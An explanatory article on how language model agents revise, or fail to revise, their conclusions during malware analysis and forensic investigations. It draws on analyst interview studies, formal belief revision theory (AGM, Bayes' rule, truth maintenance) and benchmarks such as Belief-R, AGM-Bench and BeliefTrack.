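# How language model agents revise their conclusions during multi-stage technical investigations

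## What is a multi-stage technical investigation, and what does an agent believe during one?

A multi-stage technical investigation is an attempt to find out what a technical object does, or what happened to it, through a series of steps that build on earlier conclusions. Standard examples are analyzing malware (malicious software) and reconstructing a break-in from disks and logs (digital forensics). The investigator has to commit to conclusions early, with little evidence, because choosing what to examine next requires some idea of what the object is. Later evidence often overturns some of these conclusions, and the investigator then has to revise whatever depended on them.

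Security teams now give parts of this work to agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their output. Like a human analyst, it needs to revise its conclusions. To judge whether it has done so properly, we first have to know what those conclusions are and where to find them. We can ask the agent, but its answer may not match the files it has written.

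### How a malware analyst works

Malware usually reaches an analyst as a binary, a finished program without its source code. HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* explains that a compiler translates readable code into raw processor instructions, discards the names of functions and variables, and merges functions and reorders instructions for speed. A disassembler lists the instructions in a readable notation called assembly, and a decompiler turns that into approximate C code. Both tools sometimes make errors, so an analyst has to watch for tool artefacts, which are features of the output that come from the tool rather than the sample. Reading a program in this way, without running it, is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis means running the program in a controlled setting and watching what it does.

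To learn how professionals combine the two, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 analysts at 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021). They found a three-step workflow in which the analyst obtains samples (from clients, security products or public collections such as VirusTotal), decides which deserve attention, and examines those in depth.

The middle step is triage. Samples arrive faster than anyone can study them, so analysts first check whether a new one is a variant of known malware. They compare its file fingerprints, text strings, internet addresses and behaviour with records of earlier malware, and they put variants at the back of the queue. Triage therefore affects how much scrutiny a sample gets, and a wrong verdict may go uncorrected for a long time. Fourteen of the 21 participants said recognising variants was still difficult.

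Yong Wong and colleagues describe five common workflows for the in-depth step, which differ mainly in the order of static and dynamic work and the emphasis on each. Most participants begin by running the sample or taking a brief static look at it. One described a tiered practice in which he runs the sample in a virtual machine, then on a physical computer in case it is detecting the virtual one, and only then turns to the disassembler IDA Pro.

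A program's behaviour when it runs can make it look more or less harmful than it is. A sample that does nothing may be harmless, or it may have detected the sandbox (the isolated machine in which analysts run malware), or it may act only where it finds the language setting, time zone or files of its intended victim. Sixteen participants get past such checks with methods such as debugging or altering the program. Fifteen run each sample for less than five minutes, so they can miss slow behaviour. A sample that does a great deal may be showing ordinary Windows behaviour, and one analyst warned that this misleads many people who accept sandbox output without question.

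In many samples, malware authors also hide the real program by encrypting or compressing it inside an outer one. This is called packing, and the analyst has to recover the real program before static analysis can get far. Attackers may also split an attack into stages, with a first program that downloads or unlocks a second. A participant in the study explained that the second stage often runs only if the first one loads it, so it does nothing when a sandbox runs it separately. Each component that the analyst recovers is new evidence about the program that carried it, and sometimes it completely changes the analyst's understanding of that program.

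Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, looked more closely at the reading of code. They watched 16 reverse engineers replay a recent project, which had originally taken anywhere from several hours to weeks. An engineer first gets an overview of the program, then scans the parts that look most promising, and then tests particular hypotheses by running code or by reading it closely. The last two phases form a loop, since the answer to one question raises the next. Many hypotheses start from what the study calls beacons, recognisable patterns that let an engineer guess a function's purpose without reading all of it. A request for a secure random number next to several bit-shifting operations, for instance, suggests encryption. Such a guess saves a lot of time when it is right. When it is wrong, the engineer goes on to read the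 neighbouring functions in its light. (The participants chose their own projects and knew how they had ended, so the replays may look tidier than the original work. Votipka and colleagues thought the effect small, and they asked for the dead ends too.)

The work often ends in a written report, from a short triage note to an exhaustive account, that other people act on. Threat intelligence teams, for example, link the techniques found in one sample with those in others to work out which attacks belong to the same campaign. People who rely on the report are less able to correct a mistaken claim in it than the investigator who made the claim.

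Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, based MalEval, a test of language models on Android malware, on this workflow. MalEval follows it less closely than they suggest, because Yong Wong's analysts ranked whole samples and MalEval begins by ranking functions within one sample. Zheng and colleagues also add a useful requirement, which they call auditing. An analyst must tie each claim about behaviour to specific code, and must reject an earlier detection if the evidence does not support it.

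In programming, a test suite can check whether code works, but confirming a verdict on malware can take a trained analyst from hours to weeks, according to Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026). An early mistake in malware analysis may therefore survive because no failing test exposes it.

### What an agent adds

The malware instructor Lenny Zeltser told analysts in an older one-page guide, *Reverse-Engineering Malware*, to repeat behavioural and code analysis until they had met their objectives. His current *Malware Analysis Cheat Sheet* places the use of an AI agent or automated sandbox near the start, directly after setting up an isolated lab, and advises analysts to treat the findings as theories.

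A language model by itself can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open a file. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, instructions, files and memory. The model writes a request to run a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model reads, and this repeats until the model writes its answer. Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter*, which compares models on a log-review task, ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, so a difference between the two companies' results could come from either the model or the harness. The security software company Elastic ran every model in the same harness for its own benchmark, which isolates the model's effect better, though the results still hold only for that harness.

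A harness can also include some of the analyst's judgement. In *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, Zeltser describes a server he built to connect agents to more than 200 analysis tools. At its standard setting, a single call runs about 16 of them on a Windows program. When a tool flags the function GetProcAddress as a capability, the server adds a reminder that most Windows programs import it, including harmless ones. Zeltser added these reminders to counteract confirmation bias. An agent running the same model without them may interpret the same output differently.

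A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Instructions, tool output and the model's own earlier writing must all fit in this window, and long investigations easily exceed it. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that one autonomous run in its forensics competition made 773 tool calls across 11 computer systems and 120 GB of evidence. Zheng and colleagues note that even the code of a single real-world application typically exceeds the limits of current models.

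The usual remedy is to summarize. Zeltser's server switches to summaries when the output of its tools passes about 32 KB. It keeps the key findings and saves the full output to files that the agent can open later. Many harnesses condense the agent's older work in a similar way. This lets the investigation continue, but the summary can keep a conclusion without the reasons for it. An agent may write that a block of data is "probably configuration, not yet checked", and the summary may keep only the word "configuration". The agent then works from a firmer claim than it had established.

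### Where the conclusions are

An agent's conclusions end up in at least four places: the context, its notes, the annotated database, and the draft report. Those in the context are sentences the model wrote between tool calls, and any that exist only there disappear when the session ends or the harness condenses it. The notes are files the agent writes for its own later use.

An annotated database is the file in which a disassembler such as IDA Pro stores an analyst's names, types and comments for a program. In a fresh database, functions have meaningless labels based on their addresses. When an agent renames one of them "decrypt_config", it makes a claim about what that function does, and the new name appears wherever another function calls it. Every later reading of the code starts from that claim, usually without the evidence for it. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company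 SentinelOne, made such databases the main output that agents must produce in its 2026 benchmark on the fast16 malware. *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of the group's article, says this closes off the "deductive shortcuts and approximations" typical of language models in malware triage. If an agent never understood a function, the gap is visible in the database, whereas a prose report can leave the function out.

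The draft report is the version that people will read, and an agent may write it with no person involved. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes an agent, Project Ire, that produced a function-by-function account of a backdoor without any user interaction. A report like that contains dozens of separate claims about installation, network traffic, commands and so on. Each claim may also appear in the notes or the database in slightly different words, so a correction has to reach every copy.

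### What it means for an agent to believe something

Whether language models have beliefs is an open question. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the difficulties in changing what a model "knows". A model might have one set of beliefs, as a person roughly does. It might instead simulate different speakers in different contexts, each with their own beliefs, or it might be closer to a database that passively holds what people put there. The paper does not settle the question, and studying investigations does not require an answer to it.

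An agent believes a claim, in the operational sense used here, if it states the claim or relies on it. Its belief state is the set of all such claims that its notes, files, answers and actions show at a given moment. For example, an agent that searches a block only for server addresses is relying on the claim that the block is configuration data, even if it never writes that down. Anyone with a record of the run can check for such beliefs without a theory of the model's inner life. The definition also captures what affects later work, because a colleague who takes over the database inherits the names the model chose, whether or not the model was convinced in any deeper sense.

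A mistaken claim in a file that later steps will use does the same damage however it got there, so the definition counts it as a belief even if the model wrote it merely because the prompt invited it. The definition also covers an agent that announces it has dropped a conclusion but leaves it in the database. Under a theory of inner belief, we would have to decide which of the two the agent really holds, whereas the operational definition includes both in the belief state. The state therefore contradicts itself, and the revision is unfinished.

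The definition doesn't explain why an agent clings to a claim, and it captures degrees of confidence only crudely. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express uncertainty in its wording or in the probabilities it assigns to the next word, and the two need not match. An investigator who relies on the agent's notes and actions can see the wording and whether the agent ran another check, but not the probabilities.

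### Consistency, and why it is not accuracy

Analytic consistency is agreement among an investigation's claims, and people use the word for three different things.

A report is internally consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. An agent's report is inconsistent if, for example, the agent writes in the summary that the malware never uses the network but later describes a function that sends files to a server.

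An agent is consistent across stages when the claims it still holds from earlier stages agree with its later ones. Suppose an agent labels an encrypted block "configuration" during triage, then decrypts it two days later and finds a second program inside. If the final report describes the second program but the database still labels the block "configuration", the agent's claims are inconsistent. The agent can change its mind and stay consistent, as long as it withdraws the old claim and updates what depended on it.

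Consistency across repeated runs is a property of the agent more than of any one investigation. If an agent analyzes the same malware sample twice, starting fresh each time, and concludes first that it is ransomware (which encrypts files and demands payment) and then that it is a wiper (which destroys files), the user cannot trust either conclusion without further work.

A contradiction between claims shows that at least one of them is false, but agreement is much less informative. An agent can even make its claims consistent by changing the wrong one. For example, it could keep the old label by describing the second program as "configuration that contains code", and the report would then be coherent but misdescribe the malware.

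Repeated runs have the same weakness. Suppose an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently in each run. Two runs then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 whether the agent is right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten. A user who sees only the rate of agreement therefore cannot tell whether the agent is usually right or usually wrong.

Agreement between different models is also unreliable evidence, since the same surface features may mislead them all. Models from five developers tried to autonomously triage fast16, a tool for sabotaging engineering calculations. According to Red Sky Alliance's repost, at best they identified it as a rootkit, a program that hides itself inside the operating system. Most human reverse engineers had made the same mistake when they first examined it.

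## What counts as a correct revision?

Suppose an agent has wrongly taken a program for a rootkit and then meets evidence against that verdict. It is examining a driver, a program that runs inside the operating system with high privileges. The driver intercepts file reads, so the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to its being a rootkit. It gives the other 0.2 to a code patcher, which alters the instructions of other programs as they load. From the rootkit verdict the agent has concluded that the driver's purpose is concealment. It has also recorded the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the bytes of the file. It then finds a table of rules for rewriting code, each with a pattern of bytes to look for and the bytes to put in their place. A rootkit would contain such a table with probability 0.05, a patcher with probability 0.6. (The case is invented, numbers included.)

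The agent should clearly reconsider the rootkit verdict, not the hash. Stating a general rule that gives this result is harder. Logic, probability theory and early AI research each offer one, but these rules sometimes give different results.

### The logic of theory change

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave the standard logical account of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all their logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but Isaac Levi replied that K contains what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

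AGM has three operations. Writing Cn(A) for everything that follows from a set of sentences A, they are:

- **Expansion**, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds the sentence p with its consequences and removes nothing, even if the result is contradictory.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

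The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent first gives up its belief in not-p, if it has one, and then adds p.

AGM can't represent a probability of 0.8, so suppose the agent simply accepts that the driver is a rootkit. Suppose it also accepts that every such driver is either a rootkit or a patcher, never both, and that only patchers contain rewriting rules. These beliefs imply that this driver has no table of rewriting rules. When the agent finds the table, it must withdraw that conclusion by giving up either the rootkit verdict or one of the general beliefs.

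Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. Alchourrón and his co-authors proposed taking the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selecting the best ones, and keeping only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. The agent has to supply the ranking of subsets. Gärdenfors suggested giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, which usually means keeping general laws and giving up single facts. If the agent follows this advice, it drops its verdict on this one driver and concludes that the driver is a patcher.

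Whatever ranking the agent uses, its revisions should satisfy certain postulates:

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, K ∗ p is consistent | The revised beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new information together. |
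| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent just adds it and draws the consequences. |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

Preservation is one half of Vacuity, and *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) uses the two names interchangeably. The usual list of six basic postulates has Closure instead of Preservation. Closure requires K ∗ p to contain all its own consequences.

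These postulates are weaker than they look. Vacuity and Preservation apply only when the new information contradicts nothing, and the table contradicts the agent's beliefs. In such a case an agent could throw away everything it believed, keep only the new sentence and its consequences, and still satisfy every postulate. It would lose the hash. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki, in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*, call AGM too liberal about relevance for this sort of reason. They discuss an extra postulate by Rohit Parikh, under which new information on one subject leaves beliefs on a separate subject alone. (The language-model test *AGM-Bench* uses the name "Preservation" for a requirement like Parikh's, the stability of unrelated beliefs.)

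The postulates also allow an agent to keep conclusions it should drop. K contains "The driver's purpose is concealment" but doesn't record that this conclusion came from the rootkit verdict. The table doesn't contradict it, since a patcher might conceal something too. An agent that changes as little as possible may therefore keep the conclusion after losing its only reason for it.

One remedy is to revise a belief base, a smaller set that holds only the beliefs the agent has independent grounds for. All other beliefs are derived, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they are dropped automatically when they lose their support. If the base contains the rootkit verdict and the rule that rootkits conceal things, withdrawing the verdict also removes the conclusion about concealment. The hash is in the base, and resolving the conflict doesn't require removing it.

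### Repeated revision

AGM describes a single revision, but an investigation may need dozens. After each one the agent needs a new ranking of what to give up next, and the AGM postulates hardly constrain it. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that operators which satisfy AGM can behave badly when an agent applies them repeatedly. They proposed four more postulates. The easiest way to understand these is to imagine the agent ranking every possible state of affairs by plausibility. When it learns p:

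1. The states in which p is true keep their order among themselves.
2. The states in which p is false keep their order among themselves.
3. If a p-state was more plausible than a not-p-state, it stays more plausible.
4. If a p-state was at least as plausible as a not-p-state, it stays at least as plausible.

Learning p can therefore raise p-states relative to the others but never lower them, and it doesn't change the order within each group. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) report that an earlier version of the postulates, from 1994, was inconsistent with AGM. Darwiche and Pearl fixed the inconsistency by making revision operate on the agent's whole belief state, of which the set K is only a part.

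The second condition can force an agent to discard a whole report when it learns that one part is false. Suppose a tool reports in one sentence that the driver contains a rule table and talks to a second component, and the agent accepts both claims. It later learns that there is no table. The combined report is false in every state without a table, so accepting it never changed the order of those states. The agent must now believe whatever it would have believed without the report, so it also loses its belief in the second component. That is sensible if the tool was broken but not if the agent misread one line of a sound report, and the ranking doesn't record which happened.

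Peppas and colleagues add that Parikh's postulate conflicts with Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, although each looks reasonable alone. So there is no agreed logical standard for a long chain of revisions.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule replaces acceptance and rejection with degrees of belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability before the evidence (the prior), P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards (the posterior). For the driver:

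| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the table | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rootkit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Code patcher | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The products sum to 0.16, which is P(E), and dividing each product by 0.16 gives the posteriors. The odds on a rootkit were 4 to 1, but the table is twelve times as probable under the other hypothesis, so the odds fall to 1 to 3.

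A correct report would therefore call the driver "probably a patcher" and keep the rootkit hypothesis open. The AGM agent switched directly from one verdict to the other, but a 0.25 probability of a rootkit still justifies another hour of checking if a mistake would be serious.

The probabilities of the dependent conclusions change by the same arithmetic. Suppose that, whether or not there is a table, a rootkit's purpose is certainly concealment and a patcher's purpose is concealment with probability 0.1. The probability of concealment then falls from 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, so the agent should no longer assert it. The hash is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its probability does not change.

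Hase and colleagues treat this as the gold standard for belief revision, and report the usual argument that agents who follow Bayes' rule can systematically beat others in games such as betting on future events. But applying the rule requires probabilities, and an analyst rarely has a count of how many rootkits contain rewriting tables. The rule also covers only the hypotheses on the list. Our two priors add up to 1, so no evidence could lead the agent to conclude that the driver is something else.

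An agent can also count the same evidence twice. If it sees the table in a disassembler and again in a decompiler, and treats these as independent findings, it multiplies the odds by 1/12 a second time. The odds of a rootkit become 1 to 36, a probability below 3%, although the agent has seen only one table.

### Recording the reasons

Bayes' rule gives the right probability for a dependent conclusion if the agent has identified which conclusions are dependent. A truth maintenance system tracks these dependencies. Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a component that works alongside a reasoning program and records the reasons for the program's beliefs, so that the program can revise those beliefs when a discovery contradicts its assumptions.

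Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey how such systems work. Each claim is a node, marked IN if the program currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. A justification links a node to the nodes that support it. It can also name claims that must be OUT, which allows reasoning by default. De Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986) gives the pattern: "Unless there is evidence to the contrary infer A". The record for our driver might look like this:

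| Claim | Recorded reason | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It intercepts file reads | Disassembly | IN | IN |
| It contains a table of rewriting rules | Disassembly (found later) | OUT | IN |
| It is a rootkit | It intercepts file reads, and no rule table is known | IN | OUT |
| It is a code patcher | It contains a table of rewriting rules | OUT | IN |
| Its purpose is concealment | It is a rootkit | IN | OUT |
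| The file has this hash | Output of the hashing tool | IN | IN |

When the agent records the table, the system collects every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims. For each claim, it looks for a reason that still holds, and marks the claim IN if it finds one and OUT if it doesn't. A claim with a second, independent reason stays IN. For example, "its purpose is concealment" would stay IN if the agent had also found code that hides the driver from a list of running software. So when a claim is withdrawn, an agent should recheck the conclusions that depend on it rather than automatically delete them.

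The reasons also have to be well-founded, according to the lecture summary *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*. This rules out keeping two claims only because each supports the other. For example, an analyst can easily reason that a driver hides files because it is a rootkit, and that it is a rootkit because it hides files.

If the program reaches a contradiction, the system traces it back to the assumptions that produced it, a method called dependency-directed backtracking. The simpler alternative is to undo the latest steps one by one until the contradiction disappears. If the agent had computed the hash after reaching its rootkit verdict, undoing steps in this order would discard the hash only because it came later.

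De Kleer's version attaches to each claim the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "Its purpose is concealment" would have the label {rootkit}, and the hash would depend on neither hypothesis. The system also lists combinations of assumptions that lead to contradiction, which de Kleer calls nogoods. {rootkit, the table is genuine} would be one. The agent can work out what follows from either hypothesis and switch between them without starting again. If the table turns out to be a tool artefact, the agent still has the rootkit hypothesis and all the conclusions that depended on it.

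Truth maintenance is the closest of the three standards to what an investigator needs when a claim is withdrawn, but it works only on recorded reasons. If an agent names a function "hide_file" because it thinks it is reading a rootkit, the name depends on that verdict. Unless the agent recorded this reason, no procedure can find the name when the verdict is withdrawn. A basic truth maintenance system also has no degrees of belief, so it would change the driver's classification from rootkit to patcher as abruptly as AGM does.

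### When the new information may be false

Under Success, the agent must accept whatever it has just learned. Almeida and Casals point out that this treats evidence oddly, because a new item overrides even well-established beliefs, but the next item can override it as soon as the agent has accepted it. That is a poor policy for someone reading decompiler output. The tool may have misinterpreted data as code, or it may have correctly displayed something the malware's author planted to mislead.

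Correct revision depends partly on how the agent states what it learned. The agent can safely accept "The tool printed a table", which is almost certainly true, but "The driver contains a table of rewriting rules" is an inference from it. If the agent records the two separately, it can later withdraw the inference and keep the observation.

Logicians have also developed forms of revision that may reject the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several:

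- In **semi-revision**, the agent weighs the new sentence against the beliefs it contradicts, and gives up whichever has less epistemic value.
- In **screened revision**, some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects anything that contradicts them.
- In **credibility-limited revision**, the agent revises by p only if p belongs to a set C of credible sentences. Otherwise its beliefs stay as they were.
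- In **selective revision**, K ∗ f(p), the agent accepts only a part f(p) of the information. It might accept that the driver contains a block of byte patterns, but not yet that these are rules for rewriting code.

Any of these can be used as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Suppose the agent's core beliefs include its verdict that the driver is a rootkit, the rule that only patchers contain such tables, and the rule that no driver is both a rootkit and a patcher. Screened revision then requires the agent to reject the evidence that the driver contains one, and the agent will never discover its mistake.

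Bayes' rule handles the problem better, because doubt about the tool only weakens the evidence. A correct response to doubtful evidence is often to revise partially and then check. Suppose the tool reports every real table, but also reports one for 30% of drivers that have none. The probability of a report is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 for a rootkit and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 for a patcher. The posterior probability of a rootkit is about 0.65. The agent may still consider a rootkit more likely, but it should be less sure than before and should look at the raw bytes. If they confirm the table, the probability of a rootkit falls to 0.25.

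### Can we hold a language model to these standards?

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with applying rational revision to language models. Only some of these apply to an agent in an investigation, because the paper is about model editing, in which a developer changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it gives a new answer to some question. The agent's weights stay the same, and it receives evidence as text in its context.

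Several of these problems apply mainly to model editing. A typical edit is a bare prompt and answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or supporting evidence. Tool output at least comes with the command that produced it. Editing also relies on a small amount of further training that resembles ordinary next-word prediction, and Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect this training to trigger any ability the model might have to revise its beliefs. An editor who wants to change the model's confidence must also choose whether to change how confident it sounds in words or the probabilities it assigns to its outputs.

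Their experiment shows that a language model can learn an edited fact without updating the conclusions that depend on it. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) on sentences about a hypothetical world in which some facts made others likely; for instance, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate what a rational agent would believe after each edit. The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model answered that question correctly 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

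This is strong evidence about that editing method on that model, but we can infer little from it about a large model reading a tool's output. Hase and colleagues note that a model this small lacks some basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better.

Other difficulties don't depend on how the evidence arrives, and they mostly affect the person judging the revision. What an agent should conclude depends on its background beliefs. If it thought that 20% of rootkits contain rewriting tables, rather than 5%, its posterior for the rootkit would be 0.57, and it would be right to keep preferring that verdict. An observer who didn't know the agent's estimate would mark it down for stubbornness.

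New information may also leave more than one possibility open. Hase and colleagues ask what we should believe about Obama and Trudeau if we learn that they are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or some other nationality. Similarly, evidence that a driver is not a rootkit doesn't settle what it is if there were more than two candidates.

Even experts can find it hard to say how far one fact should change the probability of another. One example is how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. My figure of 0.1 for a patcher that conceals something is no easier to defend. Vague claims make this harder, and "rootkit" is fairly vague. A driver that patches system code to hide files is arguably both a rootkit and a patcher, a combination our example assumed was impossible.

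People also tell models false things in conversation, so we want models to accept some corrections and resist others. Testers have to decide in advance which response is right for each correction.

Keeping beliefs coherent takes time. Almeida and Casals report that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and Hase and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't neglect its other goals to make all its beliefs agree. A reasonable compromise is for an investigator to immediately recheck the dependent conclusions that affect the report or the next step, and to mark the others as unverified.

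### Two opposite errors

When new evidence arrives, an agent may keep a claim that the evidence has undermined, or it may drop or change conclusions that the evidence doesn't affect. *AGM-Bench* calls the first error "belief inertia" and the second "collateral damage".

The agent has clearly failed to revise if it still calls the driver a rootkit with 0.8 confidence. It has also failed, less obviously, if it changes the verdict but leaves "purpose: concealment" in the annotated database. It has over-corrected if it discards the hash or stops believing that the driver intercepts file reads. That last observation supported the rootkit verdict but did not depend on it, so it still holds after the verdict changes.

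A test can't detect over-correction if it contains only cases where the agent should change its mind, because an agent that abandoned its conclusion at every new piece of information would get full marks. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) therefore also includes cases where the conclusion should stand. In one example, the model is told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. When then told that she will study late if the library stays open, the model should withdraw its conclusion and answer that she may or may not study late, because the new sentence suggests a further requirement. When told instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, it should keep its conclusion, because the textbooks are just another reason to study. The two added sentences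 have the same grammatical form, so the model has to work out from their content whether they affect its conclusion.

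## How well do language models revise conclusions in controlled tests?

To mark a revision right or wrong, testers need to know what the model should have concluded. Experts can disagree about that in a real investigation, so most tests use small artificial problems whose answers testers can work out in advance. These answers are much more exact in some tests than in others.

### Belief-R and what followed it

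The problem about the woman who may study late in the library comes from Belief-R, a dataset that Wilie and colleagues built in 2024 from a collection of everyday causes and effects. A model reads two premises and picks one of three conclusions, then reads a third premise and picks again. In half of the problems, the model must infer from a missing effect that the cause is missing too. For example, it reads that the woman will study late if she has an essay to finish, and that she will not study late, so it should infer that she has no essay to finish. When it then reads that she will study late if the library stays open, it should withdraw that inference, because a closed library could also explain why she will not study late.

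In 1,074 of the problems the model should withdraw its first conclusion, and in 670 it should keep it. The score averages the model's accuracy on these two groups, so a model that always keeps its conclusion, or always withdraws it, scores 50%. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the best also scored about 50%. Most of the smaller open models drew the first inference well but almost never withdrew it. The larger ones withdrew conclusions more often, but a model that did well on one group usually did badly on the other. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

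The test may account for some of this failure, since a model that kept its conclusion may have read the premises too literally. The model must decide what "necessarily" follows, and in strict logic the woman still studies late, because under the first premise having an essay is enough and she has one. The expected answer depends on reading "if the library stays open" as a further requirement, which is how people normally read it. But people also disagreed on some problems. Five people judged each one, and Wilie and colleagues discarded about a third because fewer than four agreed.

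Later tests change the premises openly. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds or retracts information over several turns of a conversation. *DeltaLogic* makes a small edit to one premise of a logic problem and repeats the question. On 30 such problems, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 67% before the edit to 47% after it. When the answer should have changed, the model kept the old one 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini-instruct's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Doing well on the original problems evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the edited ones, but both models are very small and were tested on very few problems.

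### The AGM postulates as test items

*AGM-Bench* tests seven models against the postulates from the last section, using 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. It also includes the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All seven models usually satisfied Success and Consistency, but they systematically violated Inclusion by adding unsupported beliefs and Preservation by changing unrelated ones.

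Two invented items illustrate these violations. A model believes that a driver is 40 KB and learns that the driver loads at startup. If the model then believes that the driver is malicious, it has violated Inclusion, because nothing it was told implies this. Another model believes that a driver is 40 KB and has a valid signature, and learns that the signature is invalid. If it also stops believing that the driver is 40 KB, it has violated Preservation.

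These failures are hard for an investigator to notice because the agent appears to have revised correctly. It acknowledges the new evidence, and its summary contains no contradiction. The errors are in claims that nobody was discussing at the time. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related problem in conversation, where a model acknowledges the right evidence but still gives an answer shaped by the interpretation that this evidence should have ruled out.

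The models did worse when they had to revise repeatedly. They kept information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Tests with only one revision may therefore overstate the ability of reasoning models in particular. Both models date from early 2025, and their successors may not have the same weakness.

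### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most exact test, BeliefTrack. It uses a finite list of hypotheses, and after every turn the model must name all those that the evidence so far allows. A symbolic verifier, an ordinary program with no language model in it, computes the correct list by checking each hypothesis against each piece of evidence. The model's list must match it exactly. If a later turn corrects a piece of evidence, the verifier starts again from the corrected record, so it doesn't need to trace which old conclusions depended on the mistake.

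In the first environment, Rule Discovery, a hidden rule determines which triples of numbers count as a "yes". Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend", "the sum is greater than 10" and "the largest and smallest differ by at most 5". The model first learns that (3, 8, 1) is a "no", which rules out the second candidate because the sum is 12. It then learns that (−1, 7, 8) is a "yes", which rules out the third because the largest and smallest differ by 9. Only "the numbers ascend" is left, and a "yes" for (4, 5, 6) would not change this conclusion. The actual test uses longer lists of candidate rules, including compound ones such as "either exactly one number is negative or the numbers ascend, but not both".

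In Circuit Diagnosis, the hypotheses are faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence is a set of meter readings. One sample circuit has a battery, a switch and two parallel branches, with resistors R1 and R2 in one branch and R3 and R4 in the other. Exactly one of eleven possible faults is present. The prompt includes a table of the readings each fault would produce, so the task requires no knowledge of physics.

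Xu and colleagues test three things in each environment:

- **Updating.** A turn explicitly corrects an earlier piece of evidence, and the correct list changes.
- **Preserving.** The evidence has already narrowed the list, and further turns add only redundant evidence.
- **Filtering.** The evidence stays the same, but someone adds a remark that is not evidence. The model fails if it gets the problem right without such remarks and wrong with them.

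In one case from the circuit environment, updating requires the model to bring back a hypothesis that it had correctly eliminated. The first reading is zero current through R4, which four faults would produce: a dead battery (A), an open switch (B), a break in R3 (H) or a break in R4 (J). The second reading is zero voltage across R4, which rules out J, because a broken R4 would have the battery's voltage across it. The next turn withdraws the second reading and replaces it with two others, zero current through R3 and a voltage above zero across R4. Together these rule out A, B and H, leaving only J.

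The model chose H as its answer. Xu and colleagues present this case as an example of a model that ranks the right hypothesis highly while it reasons and then outputs another. The written reasoning suggests that the model also made a simpler mistake. It misremembered the table, taking J to predict zero voltage across R4, and then chose H even though it had noted that H predicts zero voltage too.

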